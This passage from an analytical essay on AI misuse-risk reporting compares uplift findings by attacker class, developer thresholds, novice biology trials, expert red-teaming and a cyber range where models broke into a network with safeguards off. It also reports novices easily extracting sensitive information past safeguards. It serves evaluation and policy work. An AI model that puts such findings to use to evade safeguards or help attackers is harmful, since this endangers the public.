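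The scale column is less regular. It lists mass phishing for the specialist, choosing and ranking targets for the expert, and a huge increase in the number of operations for the state. A state might therefore become more dangerous even if a model gives it no new abilities. A test of whether the model can do anything the state's own hackers can't would miss this. The tool-making column separates attackers least, because four of the five human rows contain the same entry, "automated attack tool".

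The matrix does not refer to a particular model or date, so it works best as a list of questions. To fill in the cell for technical non-experts, an assessor could have some of them attempt a complete attack with and without Model M. NCSC's table, by contrast, grades the improvement in "tools" but does not specify what an attacker with better tools could now do.

### How developers word their findings

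Anthropic's recent risk reports are written in prose, with one rating for each kind of threat. The August 2026 report has 186 pages and four threat models, according to the ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). None of the four ratings is above "low". Two of the threat models concern people who misuse AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's first risk report, from February, gave each of these two its own chapter, with a description of the threat, the state of the models, the safeguards and an overall assessment.

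In *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first threshold, CB-1, covers people with basic technical backgrounds and known types of weapon. The second, CB-2, covers teams backed by experts and new types of weapon. Because the weapon changes along with the attacker, a reader can't compare the two findings to see how much skill matters. Some evidence about experts also appears under CB-1, where the summary notes that the model could save "even experts" substantial time on known weapons.

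The Mythos Preview findings for CB-1 also show why a risk statement has to include the safeguards. The model had probably crossed the capability threshold, yet Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The threshold concerns what the model could do, while the risk rating also accounts for filters, access controls and security against theft.

The wording of a threshold can change a finding even if the model stays the same. When Anthropic reworded CB-2, it raised the help required from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same judgement would have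 come close to a "yes". A cell that contains "threshold not met" should therefore also identify the version of the threshold.

Anthropic's finding on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, comes closest to a complete cell in one sentence. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new chemical or biological weapon. This statement specifies the attacker, the harm and the missing resource, but not how firm the finding is. The review notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

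OpenAI and Google DeepMind also refer to attackers in their thresholds, but each developer defines its attackers differently, so putting their findings in one table would make them look more comparable than they are.

Access routes get less systematic treatment, and Anthropic's August report describes one that its February risk report left out. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied these contractors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker. Anthropic has since changed its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

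Anthropic then used one of its models to search the exchanges, and staff read 62 flagged conversations that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But there was no risk finding for contractor access. If the findings had been set out in a table with a column for contractors, someone would at least have had to decide what to enter there, although they might well have wrongly entered that the filters were on.

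Anthropic also reports on people it has caught misusing its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. These attackers are real, which makes the attacker classes less speculative. However, a case study has no baseline for what the attacker could have done without the model, so it can't fill a table cell about uplift by itself.

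In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk attackers, but "orchestration", roughly how they organised an operation, now did. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers. If the result holds more widely, though, it strengthens the case against sorting attackers by skill.

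### A table for Model M

The table below applies these lessons to Model M and the hospital. All the figures are invented. Each finding is the attacker's chance of shutting down the network for at least a day, first without the model and then with it. The baseline is every tool available to the public on September 1, 2026, including other companies' models.

| Attacker | Public app | Programming interface | Downloadable weights | Stolen weights, if the attacker has them |
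|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% → 2%. Step trial. Medium confidence. October 2026. Refusals, filters and monitoring on. | 1% → 6%. Step trial. Medium confidence. October 2026. Refusals and filters on. | Not applicable: weights unpublished on December 1, 2026. | 1% → 21%. Step trial. Low confidence. November 2026. No safeguards. |
| Expert | 30% → 33%. Step trial. Low confidence. October 2026. Refusals, filters and monitoring on. | 30% → 48%. Step trial. Low confidence. October 2026. Refusals and filters on. | Not applicable: weights unpublished on December 1, 2026. | Not tested: no expert testers had permission to use an unprotected copy. |
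| State team | Not tested: the programming interface should help at least as much. | 95% → 96%. Expert judgement. Low confidence. November 2026. Refusals and filters on. | Not applicable: weights unpublished on December 1, 2026. | 95% → 96%. Expert judgement. Low confidence. November 2026. No safeguards. |

The novice's cell under "programming interface" means: "In October 2026, with refusals and filters on, Model M raised a novice's estimated chance of success from 1% to 6%, compared with the public tools of September 1. The assessors have medium confidence in this." The two percentages show the low starting point, which NCSC conveys with "from low base", and the size of the increase, so readers don't have to remember whether "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift".

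In a step trial, people attempt each step of the attack separately on a copy of the hospital's network, and the assessors multiply the success rates. If 10% of novices get a foothold, and 10% of novices who are given a foothold shut the network down, the estimate for the whole attack is 1%. If 100 novices attempted the whole attack instead, about one would succeed, which is far too few to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The 1% estimate may be too low, because people who manage the first step are probably better than average at the second.

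For the state team, the assessors had only estimates of the effect from experts who had worked on such operations. Those experts may have had no good way to judge what removing the safeguards would change, so the identical figures in the state team's two tested cells are weaker evidence than they look.

Confidence is low for the novice with stolen weights for a different reason. The testers gave each novice a running copy of the model, but a real novice might need someone else to set it up.

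The figures in the novice's row rise from 2% to 6% to 21% as the developer loses control of the model. If the figures are right, the safeguards on the app prevent most of the help that Model M could give a novice but make no measurable difference to the state team. A developer deciding whether to spend more on filters or on protection against theft would learn little from the average of the two rows.

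"Not tested" means the attacker might use this route but nobody has measured what would happen, so it should not count as zero. Neighbouring cells can sometimes narrow the range. An expert with an unprotected copy should do at least as well as one using the programming interface, so the missing figure is probably 48% or more, as long as the expert can run the model. The assessors could include that estimate if they labelled it as an inference. The state team's missing figure for the public app matters less, because the app is unlikely to add more than the single percentage point found for the programming interface.

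"Not applicable" is a stronger claim because it means the combination cannot occur. For example, nobody can download weights that the developer hasn't published. That entry needs a date because a leak could suddenly make it false. The stolen-weights column would then give the first estimate of what anyone could do with a downloaded copy.

Assessors shouldn't enter "not applicable" for a route that an attacker is merely forbidden to use. An Anthropic assessor might have entered it for attackers on the contractor platforms, since outside firms vetted the workers. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those firms before April 2026.

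A published table may also need the label "withheld" for results that would help attackers, so that readers at least know those results exist. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August report, although that incident concerned a model's behaviour rather than misuse by a person. Claude, which had reviewed the draft at Anthropic's request, argued that the company could have published a more abstract version.

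The figures in the cells leave out the number of attackers, the damage they would do and their chance of getting hold of the model. That chance matters most in the right-hand column, where the figures assume the attacker has already stolen the model. The novice's highest figure is in this column, but theft is the route a novice is least likely to have. The odds of theft used earlier were 1 in 100,000 for the novice and 1 in 5 for the state team.

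## How much evidence is there for each class of attacker?

In the invented table for Model M, the findings on novices and experts came from trials, while those on the state team came from expert judgement. The evidence in real assessments is similarly uneven.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give the model to half of the participants, chosen at random, and leave the other half with the baseline tools. Suppose p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. A trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if the number of participants in each group is

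n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Model M's programming interface raised the expert's chance of shutting down the hospital's network from 30% to 48%. A trial of the whole attack would need about 110 experts in each group to detect that increase. The novice's chance rose from 1% to 6%, and detecting that would take about 210 novices per group. The state team's chance rose from 95% to 96%, and detecting that would take about 6,700 state teams per group.

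Researchers have run their largest trials on novices. They rely mostly on the opinions of a few specialists for experts, and on indirect evidence for states.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Before the trial, everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory skills. The staff who scored the results did not know who had used AI.

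The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

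Most of the other measures favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers used a statistical model of all five tasks to estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, or none, but not with a very large one.

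Four in five of the novices in this trial were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so the former patient outside the hospital would probably have done worse. The organisers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the result belongs in a column for unprotected models and is weak evidence about a public app. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

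The AI group's low completion rate has two obvious explanations: laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that text cannot convey, or the models gave bad advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the first explanation. It matters which is right, because better models would fix the bad advice but might not make up for missing skill and judgement.

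To find out, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one of the core tasks, participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the hands-on work. According to the original coding, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have lacked the manual skill.

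According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. The higher figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, since people who plan well may also be more careful at the bench. But many of the failures happened before manual skill mattered.

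Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This suggests that a new trial would find more uplift. It doesn't show how much more, because the reanalysis did not test novices using the newer models in a laboratory.

### Why novices gain more on paper

Two other studies found much larger gains for novices. The first is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). This is not the Zhang who devised the six-attribute scheme for classifying attackers. The second is by the UK's AI Security Institute, and CSIS cites its main result.

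| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them with a technical background | Written questions and coding, for up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AI Security Institute, cited by CSIS | Non-experts | Writing a plan for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |

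These results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. On a written task, the model can supply almost the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices who used them, so some participants made the models' answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

The ratios also measure different quantities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, their odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34%, which is 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If half the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would give 82%, which is only 1.6 times their rate. In both cases, a reader who takes "4.7 times the odds" to mean "4.7 times as likely" will overestimate the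 gain.

The internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so its members could recover from a bad first plan. This may also have narrowed the gap.

However, a fourfold gain on a typical laboratory task would lie well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated, so small numbers are not the whole explanation. The models of mid-2025 do seem to have helped novices more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

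The written trial also has weaknesses. Ten of the 57 participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered most of the question types, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, which a typical novice would not have. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

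About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. That was in 2025, and test questions may look more innocent than an attacker's would. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the public app and the programming interface were much safer than an unprotected model.

An assessor with all three studies could split the entry for novices into planning and laboratory work, as NCSC split its table by stage of attack. Planning would show a large gain, while laboratory work would show a small and uncertain one, measured on models that are now more than a year old.

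### Experts

Developers often compare their models with experts, but this doesn't measure how much the models help experts. The AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform people with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. On a virology test described by Zhang and colleagues, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. These results make it likely that an expert could learn something from the model, but no expert used the model in either comparison.

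The laboratory trial tested undergraduates, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the models would help experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. If so, the same models that barely helped undergraduates could have helped a trained biologist a good deal.

Most of the direct evidence comes from expert red-teaming, in which a specialist plays the attacker, tries to get the model's help with a harmful task, and judges how useful that help would have been. Zhang, who proposed the attacker scheme, lists this as one of three main methods of testing for misuse, along with automated tests and uplift trials. A specialist can recognise a dangerous idea that no answer key contains, and a single convincing success is enough to show that the model can help somebody.

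A red-teaming exercise usually has no control group, so the specialist has to estimate how well they would have done without the AI. People are not very good at this, and an expert who already knows the answer may underestimate how long a colleague would take to find it.

The result also depends heavily on how many people take part and who they are. Suppose ten experts try Model M and none of them gets meaningful help. Even if the ten were a random sample, up to 26% of all such experts might still get meaningful help, at 95% confidence. With three experts, the figure is 63%. The panels that tested Claude Mythos 5.1 may have been about this small. Real panels are also not random samples, because developers recruit people who are willing to sign the contract and free to talk about the subject, which may exclude those who know most about weapons.

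A trial on experts would be better and is possible in principle. But Model M's trial would need 220 experts, who are expensive and would have to practise something close to a real attack. Researchers could use fewer experts by having each one do some tasks with the model and some without, as the ten participants in the written trial did.

Some evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". An assessor therefore cannot assume that trained people have no interest in such work or would avoid using a commercial product for it. But like Anthropic's other case studies of misuse, this one has no baseline.

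### States

Developers cannot run a controlled trial to measure how much a model helps a state weapons programme. Such programmes are few and secret, and a government that took part would reveal what its scientists cannot yet do.

A developer can still report risks it has not been able to rule out, as Anthropic did in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6 and moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic added, in a passage that Zhang quotes, that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

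Anthropic did a lot of testing but did not establish whether the model helps states. The right entry in a table would therefore be "not ruled out" rather than "not tested".

Anthropic's later statements have not settled the question it left open in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the reworded threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's policy, and Anthropic's findings since then are only about the narrower question of whether a model could replace rare specialists. A state programme may already employ those specialists and still gain from a model that falls short of the new threshold, for instance by working faster.

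Without trials, assessors can ask experts to estimate the missing numbers. Murray and colleagues did this for one type of cyberattack, asking nine security experts to make estimates, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again. The experts agreed fairly well on the chance that each step would succeed, but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. Their estimates also diverged more as the tasks the AI was assumed to have mastered became harder. The method therefore works least well for very capable models, which are most likely to matter to a state. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

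Another approach is to work out what a state lacks, as David Allison and Stephen Herzog did for nuclear weapons in a 2025 paper summarised by CSIS. They argue that, besides supplying missing knowledge to states with a nuclear industry, AI might make a secret programme harder to detect. Inspectors could also use AI, for example to analyse satellite images. This approach helps to identify which states might gain from AI, but not how much they would gain.

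Intelligence agencies have information that no laboratory can get, because they watch real operations. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more "state and non-state actors" the means to break into networks. But that judgement covers states and all other actors together, so it would support an entry in the state row only if the agency gave a separate finding for states.

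### Cyberattacks in late 2026

For cyberattacks, researchers can build a realistic target and let a model attack it, so doubts about the model's ability can be resolved sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. By November 17, OpenAI had rated two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical.

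Independent evidence followed on December 1 in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute tested models on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that models attack on their own. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find, and its defences were stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

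Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took the five hours given in the headline. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. But the conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security staff were watching for intruders, and the network had no real users or cloud systems. The institute still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be capable of more.

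No human took part in the attack, so the test does not belong to any one class of attacker. It shows what anyone might be able to do if they can reach the model without its safeguards, pay for a run and describe a goal. An amateur on RAND's scale, with up to $1,000, could afford about five typical runs. The obstacle for the novice outside the hospital is reaching the model without its safeguards. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI launched the public version with them on and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. The result therefore fits best in the novice's cell for stolen weights, though someone would still have to run the model for the novice.

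The result has no human baseline for judging how much the models would help experts or states. Experts took five months to build the range, but that doesn't show how long a human team would need to break into it. A state team could probably have broken in without the models. It might gain from running many more attacks at $168 each, but states usually want to stay hidden, and the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

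NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* discusses real attacks since September 2026 that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run attacks. Security testers originally used these frameworks to probe their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes NCSC as saying that attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks exploit no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get.

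NCSC nevertheless calls the result an uplift, because the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. This is a change in speed and scale, both of which are on CSIS's list of things to measure. A trial that records only whether each participant succeeds once could miss it. It would appear in the number of attempts per attacker, which Murray and colleagues include in their calculation but most uplift studies leave out.

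The account gives no separate findings by class of attacker. "Typical" attackers are presumably not leading states, but the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework. The NCSC notes that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so a count of detected attacks may include most careless attackers but few careful ones.

NCSC is more informative about access routes and identifies two: downloadable models and resold access to a programming interface. Suppose the developer of Model M vets every customer, but one of them illegally sells access to the former patient. The developer has then vetted the seller but not the person using the model. Its filters may still work, but it can't use its customer list to decide who belongs in the column for vetted access.

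The two accounts differ largely because they cover different models and different kinds of access. NCSC describes what attackers were doing in the autumn with the models they could get, while the institute tested one of the strongest models in existence with its protection removed. If comparable weights became public, today's typical attacker might get much closer to the access the institute had.

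### Blank and outdated cells

The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted by Zhang). One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but even after a hundred failures, a better-equipped attacker or one more attempt might succeed.

In the novice trials, the written results seemed to show danger, yet the same generation of models gave little measurable help in the laboratory, so an alarming score can overstate the danger from a particular attacker. The laboratory trial also provided some reassurance, because it made very large gains unlikely for those participants and those models. A negative result is useful when it comes with an upper limit on the effect, because "no significant effect" alone could mean that the effect is tiny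 or that the trial was too small to detect it.

A blank cell is no evidence that the risk is low. Assessors leave a cell blank when the test would be dangerous, secret or too expensive, so blanks are likely to cluster where these problems are worst, which is for experts with unprotected models and for states. These attackers may also be able to do great damage with a single success, so counting blanks as zeros will tend to underestimate the total risk.

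A filled cell can also become wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and failed every attempt on Zero Energy. A cell that used its results to describe the best available models would have been wrong by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed, on 3 of 10 attempts, a range that no model had solved before. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. The cell should therefore identify the exact version, because the model's name is not enough to date a finding.

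New tests can change a finding about the same model. Before the Zero Energy result, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The AI Security Institute then saw the same model repeatedly break into a hardened network. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error on Zero Energy helped the model. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at only 52% of Irregular's challenges on evading detection, which Zero Energy hardly tested because it had no security staff. Still, a reader who had only the earlier finding would have been too confident in a well-defended network.

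Findings that a model doesn't help attackers usually go out of date sooner than findings that it does. If a model gives novices a lot of help today, its successor probably will too, unless the safeguards improve or novices become able to do as well without it. But the successor to a model that gives no help might give some, so entries that report no help most need a date.

It is easier to date these findings than to keep them current. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November and published the results less than three weeks later. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, during which two new models came out, and its results appeared six months after the last session. Nobody can repeat a trial like that for every release. But developers could do a smaller version of what Rodriguez and colleagues did, by finding the points where bad advice held the novices back and checking whether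 the new model still gives that advice. If the new model doesn't, the old finding of "no significant effect" should no longer count as evidence about it.

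## Why do policymakers and the press want a single verdict?

The table for Model M has a gap because nobody tested experts who had an unprotected copy. Suppose the developer's board is deciding whether to publish the weights. An assessor can enter "not tested" in the table, but the board has to choose yes or no. If it publishes, it accepts whatever risk those experts pose, even though nobody has estimated it.

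The board has more options than publishing or refusing. It could open the model to vetted customers first, much as Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the cyber risk, according to *Bio hazards* (2026). But the board still has to say yes or no to each option.

### Triggers, forecasts and busy readers

A rule also needs a trigger. Suppose the developer has promised to vet every customer once Model M raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points. Access through the programming interface raises it from 1% to 6%, so the developer must vet every customer. Without the rule, the head of sales could correctly cite the table's figure for the public app, which adds one point, and the head of security could just as correctly cite the figure for stolen weights, which add 20. If they agree on the trigger before the results arrive, neither can choose whichever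 figure suits them afterwards.

People can also check a definite verdict and hold its author to it. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware would hit British critical infrastructure by 2028. By the end of that year it should be clear whether such an attack happened, apart from some argument over which malware counts as AI-powered. A finding of "moderate uplift" can't be checked that way, and an agency that publishes fifteen findings can point to the ones that turned out well.

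But a claim is checkable because it specifies an event and a date, and a table entry for one attacker class can do that too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions about a single class with the result of the laboratory trial of novices, and those predictions were easy to score. A headline verdict of "low risk" is harder to score, since one attack wouldn't prove it wrong. So this argument supports giving definite findings more than giving only one.

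A simpler reason is lack of time. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long and covers only one developer. At two minutes a page, a minister would need about six hours to read it.

Many readers would also take the same precautions whoever the attacker was. In November the NCSC advised organisations to keep devices up to date, limit administrator access and back up important files, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). A hospital should do all three whether it fears a former patient or a foreign state. Its managers need to know about attacker classes only when they choose between defences that stop only some attackers.

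Some readers may care more about differences between victims than between attackers. The NCSC's forecast to 2027 separated highly capable states from everyone else. ITPro's article on the forecast, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, included that distinction in the text but based its headline on the divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. That divide is probably more useful to someone who runs a company's computers.

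### Thresholds are verdicts about a chosen attacker

Developers' capability thresholds are a partial compromise between the two ways of reporting. A developer chooses a type of attacker when it writes a threshold, and then asks a yes-or-no question about whether each model reaches it.

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI wanted a possible "tripwire", a signal that a model called for caution and more testing. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and randomly divided each group to measure how much the model helped beyond the internet alone. The study therefore had separate results for two classes of attacker, although a tripwire gives only one signal.

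The table below shows who is helped under the main thresholds. OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, so the wording may have changed since.

| Threshold | Who is helped | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Making a known biological or chemical threat |
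| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole production cycle |
| OpenAI High, cyber | No particular attacker | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for usable flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | No particular attacker | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
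| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing new weapons without specialists it would otherwise have to recruit |

Quoting only the label leaves out most of this detail. In biology, the step from "High" to "Critical" changes the attacker from a novice to an expert and the weapon from a known one to a new one, but the labels sound like two points on one scale of danger. A model that becomes Critical hasn't necessarily become more helpful to novices.

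OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in November. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell that the rating concerns cyberattacks, or that it describes the model's abilities and not what the safeguards on the public version allow. The reader may also assume that OpenAI had a particular kind of attacker in mind, though the definition of Critical doesn't require one.

Anthropic's labels are less likely to mislead, because "CB-2" means nothing to most people and a reporter has to explain it. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) explained the risk without using the label. It quoted Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help "a sophisticated user" with dangerous biological research. Anthropic had therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It said it could no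 longer say this about its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses.

Those restrictions also affect scientists with legitimate questions. Anthropic's finding concerned one class of attacker, but the filter had to apply to a much larger group of users. This is a good argument for a verdict on the safeguards, though users who lose access would have reason to ask which attacker the verdict was about.

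### What a regulator would have to find

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026) reported growing calls for the US government to review new AI models and set safety standards. Developers currently consult federal officials voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in the article that the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks". People who hear that a model has been reviewed will naturally ask whether it passed.

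Three proposals in Congress would give such a review legal force. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law as of December 4. The proposals would require different findings, which matters most for a model with missing entries in its table of risk by class of attacker.

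Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. To approve a model, the regulator would have to find, roughly, that its release is acceptable. The missing result for experts with an unprotected copy would count against Model M, because the regulator could withhold approval until someone supplied it.

A regulator that can only block a model needs a finding that the model is dangerous, so the lack of one favours release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes a power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator might have to decide case by case how much uplift is too much, and for whom.

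The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to test the unprotected model and supply the missing result. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To do that, a regulator would need results from comparable tests on successive models, but it could use tests that don't specify an attacker.

Any regulator that weighs misuse would also have to turn uplift into an estimate of harm, and harm doesn't rise in proportion to uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk and laboratory skill is only part of what an attack requires.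 An official who assumed that the danger to the public had also risen fivefold would overreact.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into a number of deaths a year, but only for epidemics started by lone attackers. Its reviewers, who included six subject experts and five superforecasters, each gave a low, middle and high estimate. A minister could use a figure like that if it came with the range, but would need separate estimates for organised groups and states before calling the total risk acceptable.

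Policy specialists seem willing to answer a question about AI as a whole. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of over 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts considered the main threat to be a lower barrier for "less-skilled actors and states", though it is unclear whether "less-skilled" also describes the states. These answers are about the risk, so they don't show what kind of report the experts would prefer to read.

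### The headlines of January 2024

The NCSC's January 2024 table gave different findings for three groups of attackers, and the text beside it called the impact of AI "uneven". The headlines that followed didn't distinguish between attackers.

The Star ran Reuters' story as *AI rise will lead to increase in cyberattacks, GCHQ warns* (2024), and Rappler carried a longer version. Other outlets focused on ransomware, including The Record in *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact*, The Independent in *AI will increase global ransomware threat, UK cyber security chiefs warn* and TechRepublic in *UK Study*. In the trade press, Help Net Security ran *AI expected to increase volume, impact of cyberattacks*, and the law firm Slaughter and May summarised the forecast for clients in *GCHQ warns that AI will increase the global cyber threat*. Firstpost's *British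 spy agency warns rapid development of AI will cause massive increase* (2024) had the strongest wording, although the NCSC had forecast an increase in attacks without calling it massive.

The attackers were easier to find in the text. The table below includes the NCSC's own press release, headlined "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI".

| Story | Attacker class in headline | Less-skilled attackers in text | States in text |
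|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC press release | No | Yes | No |
| The Independent | No | Yes | No |
| Slaughter and May | No | Yes | No |
| Reuters, in Rappler | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help Net Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| TechRepublic | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Record | No | Only in a remark about lower barriers to entry | Yes |

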